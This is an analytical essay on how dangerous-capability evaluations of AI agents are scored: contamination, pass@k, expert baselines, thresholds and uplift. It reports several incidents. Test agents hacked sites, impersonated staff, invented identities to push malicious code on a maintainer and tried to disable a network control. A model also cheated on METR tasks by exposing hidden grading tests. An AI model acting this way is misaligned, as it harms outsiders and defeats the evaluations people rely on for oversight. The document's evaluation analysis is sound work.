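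Another remedy is to let the agent browse and then use software called a classifier to label each attempt as contaminated or clean. The classifier may miss a subtle hint. Even with a perfect classifier, the evaluator must still decide what to do with the flagged attempts, and discarding them can give a badly wrong score.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts and solves the exercise unaided in four. In the other six it gets stuck and searches for a write-up, which it finds five times. The raw score is 9 out of 10. If the evaluator discards the five contaminated attempts, the score is 4 out of 5, or 80%, although the agent solved only 40% by itself. The score is too high because discarding removes most of the attempts in which the agent got stuck and none of the others. Counting the five as failures gives the correct 40% here, but would underrate an agent that found the write-up early and could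 have managed without it. A separate run without browsing is the best check on either method, and OpenAI's filtered scores passed that check.

OpenAI had to correct one of its results because of contamination. ProtocolQA, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, presents laboratory procedures that contain a serious error and asks how to fix them. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words. Deep research scored 28% with browsing and 27% without, so OpenAI inferred that contamination had had little effect. It later reported 43% for a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing. In July 2025, OpenAI wrote in the ChatGPT agent system card that the o3 score had fallen "as a result of further decontamination efforts".

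OpenAI plotted the corrected result without giving the number in the text. It must be below 42%, the score of the median expert in OpenAI's comparison group, because OpenAI wrote that every model it plotted scored below that. The correction therefore moved o3 from just above the median expert to below. The drop may have been small, since each question is worth a little under one percentage point. But OpenAI's use of the word "further" implies that it had already removed some contamination before it published 43%, but missed some. The reassuring comparison for deep research also did not show how a different system would behave on the same questions.

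Unpublished tests avoid most of these difficulties. SecureBio gave OpenAI 350 unpublished virology questions about troubleshooting experiments, and deep research scored higher on them with browsing. Because the answers were not online, OpenAI could attribute the improvement to useful information that the agent had found and applied, without needing a classifier to separate research from copying.

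Unpublished tests are expensive to write, however, and outside researchers can't check whether the questions are good. The questions can also leak. OpenAI tests models on questions from its own job interviews and acknowledges that some may have leaked. An agent with live internet access may also go after unpublished answers, since they are still stored on somebody's computer. OpenAI's agents were looking for help with a test when they broke into Hugging Face, a hack that lasted several days according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

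An evaluator does not always need to determine which attempts were contaminated. Copied answers can only raise a score, so if the score is below the danger threshold with all of them included, contamination has not hidden a dangerous result. OpenAI made this argument about deep research, which fell short of the company's High threshold in cybersecurity even on the most generous count. If an agent is over the threshold without web access, its score is not due to the web. For example, with a threshold of 60%, an agent that scores 40% offline and 55% online is below the threshold either way, and one that scores 65% offline is above it. The decision is harder for an agent that scores 45% offline and 70% online, because it depends on how much of the 25-point difference should count.

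### Whether finding information is part of the capability

Looking things up spoils a test of how well a model reasons about biology. But a test of what a user could obtain from the agent needs web access, because finding scattered information is part of what it should measure. Someone planning an attack has no reason to care whether the agent remembered a fact, worked it out or found it in an obscure journal.

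The two views lead to different interpretations of SecureBio's assessment of ChatGPT agent. The assessment included ten questions from World-Class Biology, a very difficult benchmark that SecureBio built with experienced biologists. SecureBio chose questions that depend mainly on a thorough literature search, because the information is in a single publication or must be combined from several. ChatGPT agent answered four of the ten correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

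The agent did not improve on another kind of question. SecureBio gave it 15 hard questions from its Virology Capabilities Test that o3 usually failed, and the agent failed them too. ChatGPT agent with browsing also scored no higher than earlier models on the 350 unpublished virology questions. SecureBio concluded that the agent was roughly at o3's level on tasks where retrieving and analysing several sources helps little, and better than o3 where it helps a lot. SecureBio thought that the ability to retrieve and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

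Counting the improvement from web access seems right for a decision about releasing the product, because customers get the agent with its browser. An evaluator interested in misuse would say that this improvement is the change that matters, and that a test without web access would have missed it. An evaluator interested only in reasoning could reasonably say that the agent had become better at finding information and no better at biology. OpenAI's own criterion also supports counting the improvement. The answers to the ten questions are in scientific papers that any attacker could read and that nobody wrote to give away the test, so finding them is research in the same sense as learning a technique from the write-up of another exercise. Retrieval also involves some reasoning, since an agent that has to combine several papers must judge which ones are relevant and how they fit together.

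The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction. Suppose o3's true success rate on these questions is 15% and ChatGPT agent is no better. If all ten questions are equally hard, the agent would still get four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio also picked questions that o3 typically got wrong. If it used the same ten runs to pick them, o3's average of 1.5 partly reflects bad luck, and its true rate is higher than 15%. At a true rate of 25%, an agent no better than o3 would get four or more right about 22% of the time. The ten questions were also chosen because they depend on search, so they don't measure how often a real user would need to search in this way.

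For cybersecurity, OpenAI did the opposite with the same product and reported ChatGPT agent's capture-the-flag results without browsing, so that the agent couldn't look up solutions. The agent that customers use can always browse. Turning browsing off is defensible, because browsing had raised deep research's score mostly by letting it copy flags. But the result measures a system that nobody outside OpenAI can use, and doesn't show whether the released agent could find and apply public information about a real target.

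### Test agents on the live internet

Leaving the browser on also puts people outside the test at risk. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic leaving its research systems. The institute had been running a cybersecurity test in which agents try to break into a simulated network. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations.

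The test covered seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, though it admits that several of the actions failed only because people were vigilant.

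AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It did so partly to let them download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have the same access. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary.

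The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of the 43 runs it took part in (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. Neither percentage reliably estimates how often these models would misbehave elsewhere. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules, though agents in other runs misbehaved when the task was solvable as intended. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind.

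That last detail is also a form of contamination. The web may contain nothing about a new test before the first run, but if an agent can post to public sites, later agents may find its notes and have an easier run. Keeping the test secret and blocking every known write-up would not have prevented this.

A similar case followed in October. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reported three events in which agents probed its website and impersonated its staff during a test by the company Trajectory Labs. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents accessed no private data. Tom's Hardware reports that the instructions told the agents never to give up and asked for official answers to problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, that did not exist. About 40 agents began searching the site for administrator credentials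 and evaluation records, and sent 36,411 requests in three hours. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI had not independently verified this.

Trajectory Labs intentionally put the agents under pressure to test how they behave when given an impossible instruction, and an ordinary customer might never do this. The company says it never told the agents to break in or to impersonate anyone. It admits that it should have asked Epoch AI for permission and taken more precautions.

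Evaluators can also cause this kind of trouble by accident. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, invented a company name for the target in one simulated network, and the name turned out to match a real internet domain. The agents' instructions included the addresses of the simulated target, and most agents stayed inside the simulation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that in a handful of cases, agents tried to get into the real domain, which they could reach because the environment had internet access.

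Even a test of pure web research may lead agents to attempt hacking. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education site that publishes school statistics. The agents made more than 200,000 requests while looking for data that was public. According to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*, Transluce, the nonprofit that published the report, believes the agents were trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for web search. Nobody has confirmed whose agents they were, so the link to a benchmark is plausible but not established.

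### Choosing between a sealed and a connected test

AISI and Trajectory Labs drew different lessons. AISI wants to keep its tests realistic while controlling much more precisely which parts of the internet an agent can reach. Its evaluators will now have to justify internet access each time, and software will monitor runs in real time so it can block an agent that leaves the scope of the test. Trajectory Labs recommends strict isolation, even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

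Evaluators can resolve part of this disagreement by asking what the agent needs the internet for. If it needs software, the evaluator can download it beforehand, as OpenAI did for its offline exercises. AISI gave tool downloads as a reason for open access, but a stock of approved tools might have been enough for that purpose. If the agent needs to read web pages, the evaluator can supply a stored copy of many pages, which the agent can search without being able to send anything to anyone. The evaluator can also remove known answers from the copy and test models a year apart on the same pages. However, a stored copy becomes outdated and contains only what its makers thought to include. It would be a poor way to test whether an agent can find the one obscure paper that answers a question, unless the collection happened to include that paper.

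Testing agents on a copy of a website protects outsiders only if the agents cannot reach the original. After the first event in October, Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI agreed to continue the experiment on a local copy of Epoch AI's website. The agents still had a route to the internet, and several found ways back to the real site. Trajectory Labs did not cut the connection entirely until the last phase, when some agents tried to disable a fake control that appeared to block their network access. Evaluators can therefore use a sealed environment to observe a propensity to break restrictions without harming anyone.

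Live web access only partly answers the usual objection to sealed tests, which is that agents may recognise them as artificial and behave differently. The agents in AISI's test were acting on the real internet, but AISI still cannot say with certainty when they understood this or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. An evaluator who connects an agent to the web for realism may therefore put outsiders at risk and still not know whether the agent took the situation to be real.

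## What a benchmark percentage does and does not say

A benchmark score of 60%, for example, means little until readers know which tasks it covers, how the grader gave credit, how many attempts the agent had and whose performance to compare it with. To use the score in a safety decision, they also need a reason to think that this level of performance would bring someone closer to causing harm.

### What the percentage counts

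The percentages in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra measure different things. In ExploitBench, an agent tries to turn 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine (the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages) into working attacks. OpenAI checks for 16 milestones per flaw and adds up those the agent reaches across five attempts. An agent that can run any code it chooses gets full credit for that flaw. In ExploitGym, a set of 869 similar challenges, partial progress earns no credit. An agent that reached 8 of the 16 milestones on every flaw but never ran its own code would score 50% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

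On some tests, a score of 100% is impossible. In OpenAI's NanoGPT test, an agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is the share of the original training time that it saves, so 100% would mean training the model in no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so an agent that scores 72% almost matches the best human result, even though it is 28 points below 100%.

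A model can also know a good deal and still score low. Each of SecureBio's virology questions has between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get a five-statement question right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and a ten-statement question right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

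The choice of tasks can determine whether a new model looks better than the old one. SecureBio found that Astra scored 57.8% on its Virology Capabilities Test, the highest result it had seen, but 61.6% on its World-Class Biology test, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%.

### How many attempts the agent had

Many agent tests report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The usual way of estimating it comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The tester runs n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the c attempts that succeed. The estimate is

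pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one.

OpenAI made 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise when it tested ChatGPT agent, and reported pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If only one of the 16 attempts succeeds, the estimate for a single attempt is 1/16, or 6.25%. For 12 attempts, there are 1,820 ways to choose 12 of the 16, and 455 of them leave out the one success, so the estimate is 1 − 455/1,820, or 75%. A report could therefore correctly give the score for the same 16 attempts as 6.25% or 75%, depending on whether it used pass@1 or pass@12.

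The estimate for any one exercise varies widely. It is 0% if none of the 16 attempts succeeds, 75% if one does and 95% if two do. If the agent's true chance per attempt is 1 in 16, its true chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts is about 54%, which the formula can never produce from a single set of 16 attempts. The formula is still right on average, because high and low estimates balance out over many repetitions. An average over 100 exercises can therefore be reasonably accurate even though the 100 separate estimates are not. A simpler method is to put the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but Chen and colleagues show that this consistently gives too low an answer.

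Pass@k also does not show how reliable an agent is. An agent that solves 75 of 100 exercises on every attempt and never solves the other 25 has a pass@12 of 75%. So does an agent that solves every exercise once in 16 attempts, but its pass@1 is 6.25%, while the first agent's is 75%. The Astra card has a less extreme example from Irregular, which gave agents ten long hacking challenges. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once, with an average of 27%.

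Which of these figures matters depends on whether an attacker can retry easily and recognise a success. A hacker who steals a password knows at once that the attempt worked, and if nobody notices the failures, pass@12 or even pass@1000 may be the better guide. Pass@1 is more relevant if the first failed attempt sets off an alarm, or if someone is following laboratory instructions from an agent and may spend weeks and a lot of money finding out that one answer was wrong.

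Repeated attempts likewise make a safeguard more likely to fail at least once. When OpenAI tests whether Astra resists users who try to talk it into giving dangerous help, the model passes a test of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time.

The estimate assumes that the attempts are independent and that n is reasonably large compared with k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains. Sixteen attempts are not many for estimating the result of 12. The attempts are not independent if agents leave notes that later agents find, as they did in AISI's test on the live internet. The paper mainly criticizes a cruder mistake, which is treating the checks on one piece of code as if they were separate attempts. Suppose an agent submits one program, which passes eight of ten checks and so fails the task.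 Putting n = 10, c = 8 and k = 3 into the formula gives 100%, because any three of the ten checks must include one that the program passed.

In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI wrote that it recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts), which leaves some doubt about its method. If OpenAI picked the best 12 of the 16 attempts, an exercise with a single success would count as 100%, not 75%.

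### Compared with which experts

A model's score on a biology test is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same questions. The ChatGPT agent card compares the agent with people on three tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and the result depends on which group of people the agent is compared with.

| Test | Human baseline | Who the people were | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
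| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published procedures) | 42% median, 54% consensus | 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience | Below both |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for the 80th-percentile expert, 80% consensus | Experts with PhDs, number not stated | Above 63%, below 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% average | Not described | Above |

On the tacit knowledge test, a reader could accurately report either that the agent beat at least four in five experts or that it fell short of expert level, because it scored below the experts' consensus score. OpenAI calculates that score by taking the most common expert answer to each question and marking those answers as if one person had given them. A group marked this way can do much better than its individual members. If 19 people each have a 60% chance of getting a two-option question right, and their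 mistakes are independent, the majority answer will be right about 81% of the time. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

A consensus baseline therefore represents a panel of experts, while a median baseline represents one typical specialist. The panel seems too demanding a comparison for ruling out danger from misuse by a beginner, because a beginner with no expert to ask could gain a lot from an agent only as good as one ordinary specialist. The consensus makes more sense as a threshold for noticing something unusual, since an agent that beats it has shown more knowledge than a group of experts could easily pool.

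The virology baseline had the opposite problem. Every model OpenAI plotted scored above the 40% average, so the baseline could not separate the worrying models from the rest. One of them was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low risk in this area in 2024. Passing the baseline had evidently not been enough to change OpenAI's assessment.

OpenAI's later figures show how much a baseline can change. In the Astra card, 36 virology experts average 22.1% on SecureBio's virology questions, down from the earlier baseline of 40%. The set had shrunk from 350 questions to 322, and OpenAI now describes strict all-or-nothing marking as SecureBio's preferred setting. Stricter marking would explain a fall of this size, but OpenAI does not give the reason. The ProtocolQA baseline is still 54%, but OpenAI described it in 2025 as the consensus of the 19 scientists and in 2026 as the score of the 80th-percentile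 expert. The two measures could coincide, but a reader can't tell whether 54% is the score of a panel or of roughly the fourth-best person in a group of 19.

### How uncertain the score is

OpenAI calculated its margins of error for ChatGPT agent with a method called the bootstrap. This method simulates many new runs of the test by drawing at random from the agent's recorded attempts at each problem. The middle 95% of the simulated scores form the confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance in the agent's attempts but not in the testers' choice of problems. OpenAI acknowledges that it can therefore be too narrow, especially for small tests or problems that the agent nearly always or nearly never solves.

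Suppose an agent always solves six of a test's ten problems and never solves the other four. Resampling the attempts always gives a score of 60%, so the interval runs from 60% to 60%. Resampling the problems instead, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, gives an interval from about 30% to 90%. The narrow interval predicts how the agent would do on the same ten problems again. Evaluators usually want to know how it would do on other tasks of the same kind, for which the wide interval is more accurate. Even the wide interval may be too narrow, because resampling cannot add kinds of problems that the test lacks.

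Related problems provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In SRE-Bench, agents reverse-engineer software without seeing its source code. The test has 262 programs, but OpenAI says that they are versions of only 19 originals. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of them within four attempts. If all 262 were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. If an agent that can solve one version of an original can always solve the others, the test effectively has 19 problems, and the margin is about 21 points. The true margin is presumably somewhere between. Astra scored 99.2%, an improvement of 30.5 points, which exceeds even the wider margin, but an improvement of 10 points would fall within it.

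Scores of zero need the same care. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent and earlier models a simulated online shop to break into, with 30 trials for each setting, and none succeeded without help. Redrawing samples from 30 failures always gives 0%, which hides the uncertainty. An agent with a true success rate of 9.5% would fail all 30 trials in about one in 20 such tests, yet it would have roughly a 70% chance of getting in at least once if an attacker ran it 12 times. Such a high rate is unlikely here, because the agents found two of the shop's servers and then mostly got stuck. They did succeed with high accuracy when OpenAI gave them part of the attack code, so the zero applies to agents working without expert help.

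### Comparing scores over time

Developers replace tests as models improve, which makes scores hard to compare from one year to the next. After releasing o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI rebuilt its capture-the-flag set with more recent exercises and removed the trivial ones. Models then scored "roughly 30–50% lower". OpenAI doesn't say whether this means percentage points, which would turn an old score of 80% into 30% to 50%, or a share of the old score, which would turn it into 40% to 56%.

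OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini again on the new set, where they and ChatGPT agent performed about equally. Comparing ChatGPT agent's results directly with o3's published ones, which came from an earlier set, would have made the new agent look much worse at hacking. Rerunning old models on a new test is the best available way to avoid this problem, though it becomes harder as companies withdraw old models. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag set because recent models scored too close to the maximum for it to measure further improvement.

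Removing faulty questions can also change old results. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the task set it uses to measure how long a task an agent can complete. It raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or dropped tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities to cheat. It then re-estimated the abilities of 14 unchanged models and got somewhat different results.

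OpenAI found a fault of this kind in a protein test that it was about to retire. The agent had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred that only one would, because a label in the test environment included the phrase "single_true". The finished model scored 0.0% on the test, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the fault, it would be unwise to conclude from these scores that Astra had less knowledge of proteins.

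### When the agent cheats

METR avoids some of these problems by reporting a length of time instead of a percentage. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR estimates an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours. The measure is easier to picture than a test score, and it can keep rising after agents have mastered short tasks.

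Some doublings of the horizon are harder to achieve than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who expects each doubling to take as long as the last is relying on an assumption that fails for part of the scale.

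When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated. METR counts an agent as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same ReAct scaffold.

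| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For a person working 40 hours a week, these horizons are less than two days, nearly two weeks and almost seven weeks of work. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. As with answers copied from the web, counting the attempts as failures may underrate the model, and counting them as successes credits it with skills it never showed. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

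A safety evaluator might reasonably choose a different treatment of cheating for each threat. To judge whether the model could replace a software researcher, the evaluator should probably start from the 11-hour figure, since a researcher who fakes results isn't useful. An evaluator worried about an agent breaking out of its restrictions should look at the cheating itself, which none of the three horizons measures.

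METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach Critical, the more severe of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement. It based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend rather than on any of the three estimates, so the test served only as secondary evidence.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that are much longer or require more judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

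This supports part of a wider criticism by the writer Ramez Naam. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that test designers favour tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI systems complete much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. His comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which had not published the same detail. His criticism is also less reassuring about hacking than about research. It is easier to check whether a break-in worked than whether a research direction is good, so results from cleanly marked tests may carry over better to hacking.

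### Which score would have mattered

Even a well-measured score is of limited use if nobody knows what the developer would have done about a higher one. This complaint goes back at least to OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. OpenAI's rules at the time would have rated the model "high" risk if it could help someone with only basic training create a biological or similar threat. OpenAI rated it one level lower because creating such a threat requires hands-on laboratory skills, which it said the models could not replace. Its early evidence on those skills included three multiple-choice tests. These tests would support the rating if o1-preview had clearly failed them and they were clearly easier than coaching a beginner through laboratory work.

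The model clearly fell short of experts on only one test, which was about copying and combining pieces of DNA. A near-final version scored 39.4%, while experts had scored about 60% and guessing would give 20%. On the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, the final model scored 81%, while experts with web access had scored about 79%. On the tacit knowledge test, the near-final version scored 69.1%, and OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. By the baselines in the ChatGPT agent card, that score would be above the 80th-percentile expert and below the consensus. OpenAI might still have been right about o1-preview, but these results did not establish that, and OpenAI had not said what score would have changed its conclusion.

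In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI wrote that it compared the capture-the-flag results with thresholds under its *Preparedness Framework*, but it did not give the thresholds. In biology, it reported whether the models were above or below the human baselines, but not which baseline, if any, served as the threshold.

OpenAI has since answered part of the complaint. For Astra, it gave a numerical "indicative threshold" for each of the four tests it uses to judge whether a model reaches High in biology. TroubleshootingBench, the newest of the four, uses unpublished laboratory procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work.

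| Test | Indicative threshold (%) | Basis of the threshold | Astra's score (%) | Score with refusals counted as correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 80th percentile of 19 experts | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | Expert consensus | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4 | 63.5 |

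Astra is above two of the thresholds on its ordinary scores and above three when OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. OpenAI uses the adjusted scores because refusals can hide ability. The adjustment matters most on the tacit knowledge test, where counting 16 refusals out of 60 questions as correct raises the score from 63% to 90%. This is a generous estimate of Astra's ability. SecureBio excludes refused questions when scoring its own tests, which would give Astra 38 out of 44 here, or 86%. Either adjustment puts Astra above the threshold, while its ordinary score is below it.

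The thresholds themselves are open to question. Three are based on the 80th-percentile expert and one on the consensus. If OpenAI had also used the 80th-percentile figure for the tacit knowledge test, which was 63% in its 2025 card, Astra would have exceeded the threshold without any adjustment, though by less than one question. The TroubleshootingBench group had only 12 people, so its 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three of them, and a different 12 experts could easily have moved it by several points.

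OpenAI has not given a threshold figure in every area. In one test of AI self-improvement, agents have to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), and OpenAI says only that this is below its threshold for High. Readers can't tell whether Astra needed to diagnose one more bug to reach that threshold or all nine that remained.

Other developers have attracted the same criticism. In October 2026 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the 217-page safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in his newsletter, thezvi. He often had no way to judge what a score meant. He also objected that Google compared Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Mowshowitz sees the whole industry moving towards holistic assessment, in which a developer runs many tests and then forms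 an overall view. He thinks the three main laboratories' decisions have seemed reasonable so far. But in his view the approach fails if the people in charge only want to look careful, and none of the companies will commit in advance.

Developers can fairly reply that a fixed cutoff can be wrong. If OpenAI had committed to act only when the ordinary tacit knowledge score reached 80%, Astra's 63% would have stayed below the cutoff, mainly because the model refused some questions. OpenAI says that thresholds for three of its newer biology tests are difficult to set, and it bases them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. One of these thresholds is a correlation-like score of 0.60 for predicting how small changes affect a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, but nobody has shown that danger begins at 0.60. A cutoff can also invite gaming, because a company that wants to stay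 below 80% can train its model to refuse more of the questions, choose a weaker scaffold or retire the test.

This reply is a good argument against letting a score clear a model automatically, but a much weaker one against publishing the cutoff. A developer can commit to adding safeguards whenever a score passes a published cutoff and remain free to add them below it. If it later decides the cutoff was in the wrong place, it can publish the reason, and outsiders can judge whether the test was faulty or the result was merely inconvenient. Most ways of gaming a cutoff are easier to notice when the cutoff is public.

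### From a score to a risk

A cutoff based on experts still doesn't measure how much harm to expect. Estimating risk from a score requires a model of the whole attack: how many people would try it, what steps they would have to complete, how likely they would be to complete each step with and without the agent, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

Suppose an attack has four steps, and a beginner working alone has a 50%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of completing them. The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%. The second step is laboratory troubleshooting, and an agent scores 60% on a troubleshooting test. If the agent raised the beginner's chance at that step to 60%, the chance of completing the attack would rise to 6%. With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from one to three every five years.

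Almost everything in that calculation is uncertain, but the weakest part is the assumption that a 60% score gives a 60% chance of completing the step. The beginner might ask the wrong questions, or fail to notice which 40% of the answers are wrong. The chance might then rise only to 30%, and the total to 3%. Or the beginner might go back to the agent after each failure and do better than 60%. The agent could also help with the other steps, which the test did not cover. Two evaluators who agree on the score could therefore produce risk estimates that differ several-fold.

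OpenAI reasons about biology in the same way, but without the numbers. It tries to identify the bottlenecks along the whole path to a biological attack, and hypothesises that one of the main ones is learning to work in a laboratory, particularly the practical knowledge that people seldom write down. Its four High tests measure that knowledge. If the hypothesis is right, a rising score is a reason for concern even when nobody can attach a probability to it. If the real bottleneck is obtaining materials or avoiding the police, a model's scores on all four tests could rise from 40% to 90% with very little change in the risk.

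An explicit model lets experts disagree about one number at a time and find out which numbers matter most. In the example, doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected harm whatever the agent does, while an error in the test score matters only through its effect on one step. However, a final figure such as 6% looks measured, even though most of its inputs are judgements. Better benchmarks cannot supply the missing conversion from the agent's score to a person's chance of success. Evaluators can estimate it only by observing people who work with the agent and people who work without it.

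## Uplift to people

Uplift, the difference a system makes to what a person achieves, can be written as a formula:

uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success with the resources the person would otherwise use)

where P is a probability. If 45 of 100 people complete a task with a search engine and an agent, and 30 of 100 similar people complete it with the search engine alone, the agent's uplift is 15 percentage points. Nobody can work that out from the 45% alone, because those 45 people might all have managed with the search engine.

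The second probability is a counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without an agent, so researchers compare groups of people. Random assignment is the best method because the groups then differ, on average, only in whether they have the agent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study's design, the exact quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect. Two studies of the same model can therefore both report uplift but have very different results.

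### Whose success, and compared with what

In this invented example, 60% of people complete a task when they have a new agent.

| What people would otherwise use | Success without the new agent (%) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 50 |
| Web search | 35 | 25 |
| Web search and last year's model | 55 | 5 |

All three answers are correct. The first is rarely useful, because almost anyone who could use an agent could also search the web. The second measures AI's total contribution. The third measures what this release adds, which is most relevant to a developer's decision if last year's model will stay available anyway.

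Comparing each model only with the one before can hide a large total increase. If ten releases in a row each add 5 points, every one looks minor, but together they add 50. A developer can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as web search without AI. Models that anyone can download belong in the comparison too, since their developers can't withdraw them.

Uplift also depends on the person's expertise. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of how AI might contribute to biological threats, AI can give beginners easier access to information, but they still lack experimental skills and tacit (unwritten, practical) knowledge. Experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. Experts in the field itself are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new abilities.

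Counting only completed tasks can hide an expert's uplift. If experts complete a task 90% of the time without an agent and 92% with it, the measured uplift is 2 percentage points, even if the agent halves the time they need. Completion may be the right measure for beginners who would give up without the agent.

Earlier studies differed in most of these respects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists a randomised exercise from 2024 in which 15 teams played attackers. Teams with a language model and the web did not do significantly better than those with the web alone. It also lists a later controlled trial in which people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. An uplift figure therefore applies only to the model tested,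 even among models of the same generation from the same developer.

### Points and multiples

The formula gives absolute uplift, in percentage points. Researchers often report relative uplift instead, which is the first probability divided by the second. If one agent raises a success rate from 1% to 2% and another raises it from 40% to 80%, both give a twofold relative uplift, but the absolute uplift is 1 point for the first and 40 for the second. With 50 attempts a year, the first agent would add one success every two years and the second would add 20 a year.

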